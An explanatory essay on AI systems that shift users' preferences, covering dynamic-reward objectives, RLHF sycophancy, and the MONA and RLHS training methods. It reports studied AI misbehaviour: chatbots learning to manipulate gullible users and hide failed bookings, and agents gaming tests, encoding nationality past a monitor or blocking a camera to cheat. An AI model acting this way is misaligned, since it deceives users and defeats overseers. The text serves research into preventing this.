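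A platform could use the same method to estimate a baseline by giving a random group of new users an unpersonalized feed from their first day and following them for a year or more. They would have to be new users because the X experiment suggests that existing users would still be influenced by the algorithm. This would show how preferences develop on average without personalization. To score recommendations for a particular user, the platform would still need a model to predict how she would have differed from that average.

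## A conspiracy theorist and a poet: eight objectives compared

Even if a platform could predict exactly how a user's tastes would have developed without its recommender, it would still have to decide whether those tastes should count. Carroll and colleagues took up this question in their 2024 paper about Alice and her fast food. They assumed that the designer already knows every judgment a person might come to hold and what would cause each one. They compared eight ways of choosing among those judgments and found a fault in each.

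### A model in which the judge can change

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which has one fixed reward function. The *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP) lets the reward function change. It has five parts:

- a set of states $S$ that the outside world can be in;
- a set $\Theta$ of cognitive states that the person can be in;
- a set of actions $A$;
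- a transition rule $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$, which gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person;
- a reward function $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ for each cognitive state $\theta$.

A cognitive state includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as beliefs, moods and tastes. It may therefore change because of manipulation, good teaching or hunger, and the model treats all three the same way.

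A designer could instead count the person's mind as part of the state of the world and keep a single reward function. Each event would then get one score, most naturally from the judgment the person holds at the time. A DR-MDP scores each event under every judgment, including those the person doesn't hold at that moment. The additional scores matter because people have views about futures in which they would think differently.

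Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to an inaction policy, which always does nothing. The *natural evolution* of a person's cognitive states is how they develop under this policy. A policy *influences* the person if it changes the probability of at least one course those states could take, compared with inaction. An objective creates an *incentive for influence* if every optimal policy under it influences the person.

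A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal under all the judgments the person could reach. The designer then has to decide which of those judgments to use.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

At each step, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he has his original outlook at the next step.

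| Bob's judgment | Showing conspiracies | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Before he becomes a conspiracy theorist, Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he comes to believe it. Once he is one, he wants the system to always show it to him, even if he stops believing it. No policy is best by both judgments, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

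Under what Carroll and colleagues call *real-time reward*, the designer scores each step by Bob's judgment at that step. The first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so constant exposure over $H$ steps totals $100H-200$, while doing nothing totals $10H$. Doing nothing scores higher over two steps (20 to 0), but exposure scores higher over three (100 to 30) and ten (800 to 100).

Real-time reward adds up scores from two judges, the original Bob and the conspiracy theorist he would become, without a common scale. If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his original judgment might reasonably give exposure a score below −800 instead of −100, which would be enough to stop the system over ten steps. But the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, the original Bob would have to go lower still, and this could continue indefinitely.

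Another example in the paper shows the problem with adding these numbers more clearly. Under his original judgment, a person rates inaction 5 and influence 0. Under the changed judgment, he rates inaction 25 and influence 20. He prefers inaction by the same margin in both cases. But because he rates everything higher under the changed judgment, the best policy over ten steps influences him nine times and scores 185, while constant inaction scores 50.

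*Initial reward* avoids this because it scores every step by a single judgment, the one held at the start. If Bob starts with his original outlook, the system leaves him alone. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing him conspiracies, although he would have lost interest after one step without them. This is lock-in, and the system can actively enforce it. If some chance event returned Bob to his original outlook, the system would go back to showing him conspiracies, which he would now rate −100.

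Checking Bob's judgment again at every step helps only with chance events like that one. Carroll and colleagues note that initial reward then becomes essentially the same as the planning of the TI-ignoring agent in the rocks-and-diamonds example. Such a system stops showing Bob conspiracy material as soon as he changes his mind, but until then it keeps showing him material that sustains his beliefs. Retraining the system on his latest ratings may not help either, since he will ask for more of the same.

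A simulation from 2026 suggests that lock-in doesn't even require a reward. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, each user's values follow slowly changing social conditions. Each user's assistant keeps a running average of that user's past values, and talking to the assistant pulls the user toward this average. For a single user and a steady rate of change, the user's values end up behind current conditions by

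$$\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}$$

steps, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's pull, $\lambda$ is how fast it updates its average, and $w$ is how fast the user learns from experience. With the default settings ($\alpha=\lambda=0.1$ and $w=0.05$), the user is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 steps without an assistant. If the pull is five times as strong, the lag grows to 120 steps. If the assistant instead updates five times as fast, the lag falls to 24.

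The user may have trouble noticing this. The assistant's average is only $1/\lambda$ steps behind the user's values, or 10 steps by default, however strong the pull is. A user who trusts the assistant because it agrees with her can't learn from that agreement how far behind they both are. But the model makes the assistant look worse than it need be, because the best values in the model are whatever current conditions call for, and the assistant knows nothing about those conditions. It can therefore only hold people back.

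### Derek and his poetry

Lock-in at least keeps people as they were, but a fixed judgment can also reward changing someone, as the case of Derek shows. Carroll and colleagues adapted it from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it on his own, but his assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would come to hate the life.

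The best policy by Derek's initial judgment is to make him a poet and keep encouraging him for as long as the interaction lasts. His judgment ends up opposed to the one the designer recorded, and by his new judgment each further step is worth −10. Carroll and colleagues point out that this loss has no limit. Someone could construct an example in which serving a person's initial judgment causes any given level of misery.

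It is less clear whether the assistant has wronged Derek. He wanted to be a poet even at the cost of his happiness, and people often respect such wishes in others. But he chose this before he knew what a poet's life was like. The assistant keeps pushing him after he has found out, because his new opinion doesn't affect its score.

### Direct and indirect incentives

Derek's case is compatible with the rule that an agent has an incentive to control a variable only if that variable lies on a path to the reward. They seem to conflict because every optimal policy changes his later judgment, even though that judgment doesn't affect the score. But the rule and the claim about Derek use different definitions of an incentive.

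Everitt and colleagues ask whether the score would change if only the variable in question were different. Suppose Derek had become a poet and kept loving it, while the assistant acted exactly as before. As long as he wrote just as much, the total would be the same by his initial judgment. The assistant therefore has no *direct* incentive to make him hate poetry. His unhappiness is a side effect of his being a poet, which does raise the score.

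Carroll and colleagues ask whether successful optimization will change the person, for whatever reason. Their definition includes side effects, and their extreme example is an objective that only rewards acting at random. The reward doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, but the system's random actions may still change people in a regular way. They chose the broader definition partly because of the drift in Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender.

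The broad definition is better for predicting what will happen to Derek, while the narrow one gives a better idea of what a more capable system would look for new ways to do. The broad definition also covers effects that we would hardly call incentives. Under it, even an assistant that simply cooks well has an incentive for influence if its good dinners make a user slightly more fond of good dinners.

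Initial reward gives an assistant a direct incentive to influence Charlie, another man in Carroll and colleagues' paper, although they accept that it removes such incentives. It does remove them for Bob and Derek. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always falls one short of his target, so he drinks one. His assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and drinks two. By his initial judgment, this raises the daily score from −1 to 0. By his new judgment, the score is −5, because he is now anxious as well as short of his target.

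The assistant raises its score by making Charlie afraid, which changes his target and therefore how much he drinks. If it gave him the same warnings but his target stayed at two, he would still drink one unit and the score would stay at −1. The privacy assumption fails here, as it did with the exaggerated fear of pasta, though Carroll and colleagues admit that their example is somewhat implausible.

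The same kind of path can produce lock-in. Carroll and colleagues imagine a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which a person and a robot make soup together. The person gets extra enjoyment from certain jobs and comes to like whichever job he does. Let $\theta$ be the weight he puts on carrying onions and $1-\theta$ the weight on delivering plates. Each onion he carries moves $\theta$ halfway toward 1, and each plate he delivers moves it halfway toward 0.

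He starts at $\theta=0$, caring only about plates. Each plate of soup needs three onions, so someone who loves onions can enjoy himself more often. Under real-time reward, the robot therefore has an incentive to block the plates until he gives up and learns to like onions. Under initial reward, it instead has an incentive to keep his taste from changing by stopping him from ever putting an onion in a pot. A single onion would raise $\theta$ to one half, and he would then spend time on a job worth nothing by his initial judgment.

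### How far ahead the system plans

In both Bob's case and the dinner example, influence was worthwhile for the system only if it counted enough future steps. This might suggest keeping the horizon short, and Carroll and colleagues prove a result that seems to support doing so. The result applies when a person can change only once, the change is permanent, and chance plays no part. If the long-run average reward per step is higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it, then with a long enough horizon, every policy that is optimal for real-time reward will cause the change. This is because the system gives up reward only once to change the person, while the gain keeps accumulating.

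A longer horizon can also remove an incentive. In one example from the paper, doing nothing earns 1 at each step. Influence earns −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, falling by 1 each step after that.

| Steps the system counts | Influence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Impossible |
| 2 to 5 | Possible but not worthwhile |
| 6 to 15 | Optimal |
| 16 or more | Not worthwhile |

Over six steps, influence earns 10 and doing nothing earns 6, but over sixteen steps, influence earns 15 and doing nothing earns 16. In some cases, the optimal choice keeps changing as the number of steps grows. In one of them, influence earns 1 at every step, while the alternative earns almost nothing at the first step, then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. Influence is then optimal only when the number of steps is odd.

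In the clickbait example, the shortest horizon causes the problem. Suppose a trusting reader rates clickbait 3 and proper news 2. One piece of clickbait permanently disillusions her, and she then rates news 1 and clickbait 0. These numbers are made up, but the structure is that of Carroll and colleagues' example. A system that looks only one day ahead shows her clickbait first and news afterwards, which scores 12 over ten days. A system that looks two or more days ahead and replans each morning shows her only news and scores 20.

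If the designer scores all ten days by her initial judgment, lengthening the horizon doesn't help. Clickbait appears to score 3 every day, or 30 in total, so the system never stops showing it. By the judgments she actually holds each day, it scores 3 on the first day and 0 after that. Using her initial judgment keeps the system from raising its score by changing her mind, but it also leaves her later disappointment out of the score.

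A designer may also be wrong about how far ahead a system plans. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose videos by predicting how long the user's whole session would last. It seemed to plan only one step ahead, but a session's length depends on everything the recommender shows afterwards. Carroll and colleagues argue that repeatedly retraining such a system on the results of its own choices will gradually produce the same policy as planning over the whole session, if the system's predictions are accurate enough.

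A longer horizon can also remove one kind of influence and reward another. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to get rid of clickbait. Carroll and colleagues warn that such a change could in principle reward recommenders for fostering addictive habits, which take longer to have an effect. Whether real recommenders discover such strategies is an open question.

### Eight objectives

The next table lists the eight objectives. Here $R_\theta(t)$ is the score of step $t$ under judgment $\theta$, and $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total score for policy $\pi$ when the designer scores every step by $\theta$ alone.

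| Objective | What the designer asks for | Judgment used | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Highest $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$ | The one held at each step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Highest $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$ | The one held at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Highest $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)$ | The one held at the start | Lock-in, or misery like Derek's |
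| Natural shifts reward | Highest $\sum_t\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(t)$ | Those the person would have held under inaction | Can still reward harmful change |
| Constrained real-time reward | Highest $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$ without changing the natural evolution | The one held at each step | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Highest $R_{\theta_t}(t)$ at each step alone | The one held at that step | Allows quick influence and can't plan |
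| Privileged reward | Highest $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)$ | One that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | $EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})$ for every $\theta$, with no wasted improvement | All that the person could reach | Often allows only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policy under each objective for Bob, Derek and the clickbait reader, with Bob starting from his original outlook.

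| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Shows conspiracies | Leaves him alone | News, with clickbait on the last step |
| Final | Shows conspiracies | Encourages him until the last step | News |
| Initial | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
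| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait until she loses trust |
| Privileged | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

Final reward restricts the system least. It makes exposing Bob worthwhile even with a horizon of one step, because only his preferences after the exposure count. Its policy for Derek is stranger, since it encourages him until the last step and then stops. Presumably, stopping restores his old ambition, so at the end he judges his years as a poet favorably.

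**Natural shifts reward** improves on initial reward in one respect. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, then without the system he would hold that view for one step and return to his original outlook. The objective therefore scores the first step by his judgment as a conspiracy theorist and all later steps by his original judgment. The best policy shows him conspiracies once and then leaves him alone.

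This escape from lock-in works only if the person would have changed without the system. Derek would have kept dreaming of poetry, so his natural judgment is the same as his initial one, and the assistant makes him a poet. The clickbait reader would have kept trusting her feed, so she gets clickbait every day. Better estimates of natural preferences wouldn't help in either case, because the estimates in the model are already perfect. The user who found out she hates oysters would also keep getting them.

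**Constrained real-time reward** forbids side effects. The system may please the person as she is at each moment, but only in ways that let her judgments develop exactly as they would have without it. Any exposure breaks this condition for Bob, so the system must do nothing.

This condition would be even harder for real assistants to meet. Almost any useful conversation changes what someone believes or feels, which are both part of the cognitive state. A designer would have to allow some small departure from the natural evolution and specify how small and in which direction. The rule also forbids preventing a bad change. If Bob's friends were about to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, the system could not show him an article that would change his mind.

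### A veto for every judgment

The objective that Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD doesn't try to prevent influence. It allows influence that the person would accept under every judgment she could reach, in two stages:

1. The designer takes each reachable judgment in turn and uses it to score the policy's whole course and the whole course of inaction. If the policy does worse than inaction under any of them, the designer rejects it. A policy that passes is *unambiguously desirable*, which is the "UD" in the name.
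2. Among the policies that pass, the designer drops any that another one beats under at least one judgment without doing worse under the rest. Economists call the remaining policies Pareto efficient.

ParetoUD never requires the designer to compare one judgment's numbers with another's, the comparison that caused real-time reward to fail. In the paper's example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an assistant could persuade Taylor to do either. The future cook and the future teacher would disagree about which career is better, but both would agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore allows the assistant to persuade Taylor either way, but doesn't determine which career it should choose.

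For Bob, it allows the AI only to do nothing. Under his original judgment, each exposure makes the total 110 points worse than doing nothing, and the conspiracy theorist's enthusiasm can't make up for that.

This veto extends even to judgments the person will never hold. Suppose the dinner assistant could persuade its user that every evening meal is harmful, but has no intention of doing so. Under that judgment, any dinner is worse than none, so ParetoUD would forbid the assistant from serving dinner. A more persuasive system can bring about more judgments, so it would have to satisfy more of them, and a very persuasive one might not be allowed to do anything.

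Carroll and colleagues see excessive caution as the main drawback of ParetoUD, but it can also be too permissive. If the user in the original dinner example would have no dinner without the assistant, inaction is worth 0 under both her initial judgment and her judgment as a pasta lover. Ten varied meals are worth 60 under both judgments, while ten pasta dinners are worth 30 under the first and 90 under the second. Both plans beat inaction under both judgments, and neither beats the other under both, so both pass. The assistant may therefore serve her pasta every night, even though she would initially much rather have variety. If it can also change her taste while she eats, without making her dinners any worse, that passes too.

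The protection is therefore limited by how well off a person would be without the system. The more she depends on an assistant, the worse off she would be if it did nothing, and the more it can do to her while still leaving her better off than she would be alone.

Charlie's case shows another gap, because the best policy that Carroll and colleagues list for him under ParetoUD is to frighten him into aiming for three units of water. Presumably it passes because he prefers drinking two units to one under each of his possible judgments. His anxiety doesn't count against it, since an anxious Charlie would be equally anxious about both policies. Under real-time reward, the anxiety counts and the best policy is to leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues mark the ParetoUD policy as hard to assess. They acknowledge that the reward functions in a DR-MDP score what happens in the world but can't directly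 score a change from one judgment to another.

### Whether any formula could be enough

The paper concludes that each of these objectives either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that it often allows only inaction. ParetoUD can have both problems, depending on how bad inaction is.

The evidence is a few very small examples. Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers and decided which outcomes were undesirable, and they invite readers to disagree. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would. In Bob's world, the system can only influence him or do nothing, but a real assistant can usually find something that nearly every version of its user would welcome, such as fixing her printer. Most of the eight objectives would then lead it to do the same sensible thing.

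A stronger argument for the conclusion involves Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. A digital trainer can nudge her to exercise, which gives her energy. When she is tired, she rates being left alone 10 and a nudge −100. When she has energy, she rates being left alone −100 and a nudge 100, and she wants to be nudged even at times when she will be too tired to welcome it.

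These numbers are the same as Bob's, and nothing else in the model distinguishes the two cases. Many people would nudge Diana but would not show Bob the conspiracies. A formula that uses only the numbers can't make that distinction, so the designer has to add something the model leaves out, such as the difference between exercise and a false belief.

A defender of formulas could answer that the model should include that difference. Carroll and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that a designer could collect everything relevant, particularly for a system used in thousands of situations. They add that people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose judgment counts, and hope that AI systems can do the same.

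In 2026, Kanwal and Tran built directly on this work, arguing that ParetoUD shows how a demand for robustness alone "collapses alignment into triviality" without a way to evaluate changes in preference. That describes Bob's case well, but the pasta dinners show that the same demand can also permit too much. They propose making the development of a person's evaluations part of what the system should get right, instead of only the choice of which evaluations to obey. This would give a designer grounds for treating Diana and Bob differently, but only after someone had specified which kinds of change are good.

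## Language models trained on people's ratings

The developers of a chatbot can't wait until someone has settled which changes of mind are good. They collect ratings and train on them, and the time at which people give those ratings largely determines which judgment the chatbot serves. Three arrangements are common:

- Paid raters read finished answers, usually two at a time, and pick the better one.
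- Users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on replies they have just received, and the developer trains the next version on those clicks.
- The developer fits a reward model to ratings from an earlier period and then stops updating it. The chatbot trains on this model's scores, and nobody rates the new answers.

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), combines ratings of finished answers with a reward model. Carroll and colleagues compare it to two of their eight objectives. It resembles final reward because raters judge an answer after it is complete, and myopic reward because each answer is scored separately. If the developer instead keeps a reward model fixed and trains the chatbot over long conversations, the result is closer to initial reward.

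### What a fixed reward model records

A reward model gives each answer $y$ a number $r(y)$. In the usual version, developers adjust these numbers until

$$P(\text{raters prefer } A \text{ to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

matches the choices that raters made. If raters pick A over B 73% of the time, A's score ends up about 1 point higher.

Once a reward model is trained, later conversations can't change how it scores the chatbot. If the chatbot persuades a user in June to let it make her decisions, her new opinion doesn't raise the chatbot's score from a reward model trained in March.

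However, the raters had read the answers before they rated them. Suppose a rater compares two answers to a question about mortgages. If she had time to check the facts, she would give 6 to the careful, correct answer and 3 to the confident, wrong one. But the confident tone convinces her, and she gives the wrong answer 8. The reward model learns to score such answers highly, and the chatbot learns to write them. The chatbot has no incentive to change anyone's mind, since the reward model now rates its answers instead of people, but it still gets high scores for writing the kind of text that changed a rater's mind months ago.

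A fixed reward model is only partly a pre-influence judgment. The chatbot being trained can't have influenced it, but earlier answers could have. When developers collect new ratings on the newer chatbot's answers, each version can also influence the judge of the next version.

Nobody has established how much of the flattery in current chatbots comes from this process. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational. That evidence often doesn't show whether models become more sycophantic (prone to excessive agreement or flattery) because of the learned reward, the training algorithm or the combination of the two.

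### Learning which users to flatter

A user who clicks thumbs-up is rating a conversation she has just had. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did. It also found that even brief exchanges with a sycophantic model left people less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that they were in the right. If those people then rate the conversation, they judge it while holding an opinion that the model has just strengthened.

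Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a developer trains directly on such ratings. Other language models played the users. In each round, the chatbot talked to thousands of simulated users, they gave it thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained it on the results. They used four settings:

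| Setting | What earned a thumbs-up | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a trip | News that the booking had worked | To hide errors, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about a risky act | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse extreme views |

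The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and at first behaved well almost everywhere. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large, changed in the same way.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made most users hard to exploit. Only 2% gave positive ratings to harmful encouragement, and the background information for these users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful wishes in this group and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Among 1,000 users, encouraging everyone would please only 20, while encouraging just those 20 and giving the rest appropriate advice would please everyone. The targeting also appeared when the background information didn't mention gullibility.

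A developer could easily miss this, because after training with users of whom 2% were susceptible, the chatbot scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behavior, but they improved scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had a separate language model read each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. This often helped, but it sometimes replaced one harmful behavior with another. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the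 harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

The filter applied a fixed standard that simulated users' approval couldn't change, so an uninfluenced judge wasn't enough here. Users' own earlier judgments wouldn't always have helped either. The susceptible users in the therapy setting already wanted encouragement, the political users already held their views, and a traveler who believed the chatbot's lie didn't know that the booking had failed. But the chatbot did try to change users' minds when it discouraged travelers from booking. It also did so in the advice setting, where it made users more likely to take a harmful action and earned better ratings afterward, though Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic.

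They didn't test real users, because repeated deployment would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They argue that the results matter if even a small minority of real users would give ratings like these. Using paid raters is safer in one respect, because the chatbot usually knows nothing about who will rate it and so can't tailor its behavior to that person's weaknesses. It can still learn whatever works on raters in general.

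### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The update had made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

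OpenAI believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. But this was an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so OpenAI's account doesn't isolate the effect of user feedback. It also contains no evidence that the model changed what users valued.

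Users' approval also misled OpenAI before release. A small group tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but the company launched it because of the positive signals from users.

OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A user who follows flattering advice may regret it a month later. A rating collected then can record her regret, but the chatbot will also have had another month to influence her.

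### Approving a step before its consequences

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues proposed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). An overseer rates each step before seeing what it leads to, based on how useful she expects it to be for the rest of the task. The step earns no credit for any later reward.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action $a$ in state $s_i$ that maximizes

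$$r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}[v(s_{i+1})],$$

where $v(s_{i+1})$ is the total reward expected from the next state onward. MONA instead maximizes

$$r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. As with decoupled approval, the agent gets credit for later benefits only if the overseer foresees them. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has a control incentive over its immediate reward and approval, but not over later states or rewards.

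In the dinner example, MONA gives the first evening no credit for the nine evenings of highly rated pasta that follow. If the user judges the plan beforehand and expects to dislike it, the assistant has no reason to carry it out.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings, and in each they compared it with ordinary training on the same step-by-step rewards.

**Writing tests and code.** A language model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. It earned up to 1 point if the tests were valid and correct, and up to 1 point for the share of tests that its code passed. Nothing rewarded tests for covering the whole problem. For example, thorough and trivial tests might both earn 0.9, and the code might then pass half of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with both rewards,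 which total 1.9 for trivial tests and 1.4 for thorough ones. MONA credits that step with only the 0.9, so trivial tests have no advantage.

The experiment went as this arithmetic suggests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. It got high scores in training, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it scored lower in training and wrote better code. (In the made-up numbers, thorough tests have no advantage either. A developer who wants them needs an overseer who rewards coverage.)

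In one experiment, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, such as by describing a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and an English applicant's identical finances with more suspicion. The monitor found almost nothing, but the model's decisions changed when the researchers changed only the nationality. With MONA, the decisions didn't depend on nationality, and the model scored about as well as was possible without using nationality.

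In a small grid world, an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 on each step when it doesn't. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for a neural-network agent, using data released by the original researchers. With ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and did the intended task in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect approval, it never cheated and did the intended task in 99.9%.

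In all three settings, an early step earns nothing extra by itself but makes a later reward easier to get. MONA removes the incentive for such plans even if no overseer would recognize them as cheating. This is its main advantage over the usual practice of changing the reward whenever someone notices bad behavior.

### The cost of judging early

An overseer can fail to see the value of a good plan. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A human overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so training with MONA might never have produced it.

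Approval also has to be accurate. When the researchers added noise to the approval in the camera setting, the agent needed credit for more future steps to do the task well, and this longer horizon made cheating more likely. At some noise levels, though, the agent still did the task without cheating when the horizon was set correctly.

Heath replaced perfect approval with the predictions of a simple learned model. In the best reported run, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at almost everything has few chances to cheat. Training was also very short, at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most configurations were run only once. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring back the cheating.

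In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time. They thought developers could still detect and correct most cheating in those systems. They also thought the method might become necessary, though not sufficient, once developers could no longer do so.

### Influence within one step

MONA doesn't prevent an action from influencing its own approval. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still gain by convincing a human rater that the action will turn out well, and that the method can't prevent flattery within a single reply.

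For a chatbot, the natural step is one reply, which is long enough to contain a whole argument. In Williams and colleagues' therapy and political settings, the conversation ended after one reply, so training already optimized only a single step, as it would under MONA. MONA would therefore have changed nothing unless the overseer was someone other than the user. In their advice setting, the first reply influenced the user's action and therefore her later ratings. MONA would presumably have removed the incentive to influence later ratings in this way.

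Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. This works better for actions such as running a command than for persuasion, since a single sentence can mislead someone. They also suggest letting the agent explain its action before the overseer rates it. The explanation would help her see the value of an unusual plan, but they warn that it also makes the agent more likely to influence her within the step.

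### Rating after the consequences

A rater who hasn't seen the consequences of a chatbot's answer has to predict them, and the chatbot can influence her prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore has raters judge the answer after seeing its consequences. A language model simulates these consequences, since real ones may be slow to appear or harmful.

Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation, and let $EU(s,z)$ be the benefit she can expect if the world is in state $s$ and she acts on what she now thinks. A rating given immediately reflects

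$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}[EU(s,z)],$$

where $b$ is what she believes about the world. A rating given in hindsight reflects

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[EU(s,z)],$$

where $P$ is the simulator's estimate of the world. The conversation affects $z$ in both formulas, because the chatbot's advice is supposed to affect what she does. But in the second formula it no longer affects what she thinks the result will be. This holds even if the simulator makes mistakes, provided that it never sees the conversation when it estimates the state of the world.

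Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings learns to claim that two of them do, because this pleases customers. With simulated hindsight, the simulated customer buys one, learns that it isn't 8K and gives a low rating. The chatbot then learns to say that no suitable television is available.

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses, using a larger language model as both the customer and the simulator. They measured *true utility*, which is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if she buys something that fails her requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price she paid. Satisfaction rose and true utility fell as the chatbots trained on immediate ratings, but both rose when they trained on hindsight ratings.

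The researchers then tested the shopping chatbots on 200 people. Each participant talked to one of the two chatbots, made a choice and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| Training | First rating | Rating in hindsight | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
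| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The first ratings are almost the same, so a developer who saw only those would have no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot. However, the task favors hindsight, because each participant had a stated requirement and a single fact revealed whether the product met it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that consequences that unfold in many stages would need more elaborate simulation.

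### Earlier or later

Hindsight corrects the rater's beliefs, but the method assumes that her preferences stay the same. It would catch the dinner assistant that passes off a frozen meal as fresh, but not the one that gives its user a taste for pasta, because she would look back on nine pasta dinners and rate each a 9.

| When the person judges | What she can take into account | What the answer may have changed |
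|---|---|---|
| Before reading the answer | A description and her own forecast | Nothing |
| After reading it | The answer's claims | Her beliefs and tastes |
| After simulated consequences | A forecast she didn't have to make | Her tastes and her simulated choices |
| After real consequences | What happened | Her tastes, habits and circumstances |

Simulation could let a user judge before the assistant influences her, with much of the information she would otherwise get only later. A designer could simulate all ten dinners and show them to her before the assistant has said anything to her. She would then judge the pasta by her original taste. But she might find it hard to imagine liking something she doesn't yet like, so she could reject a change she would later have good reason to welcome.

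Farquhar and colleagues have a different objection to hindsight. In a variant of the loan experiment, they had a frozen model read each summary and make the loan decision, and the summary earned approval if that decision scored well. The model in training again hid nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on it. MONA's short horizon didn't prevent this, because the approval now contained the later reward. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer. For very capable systems, they think it is safer to use foresight and find other ways to deal with flattery.

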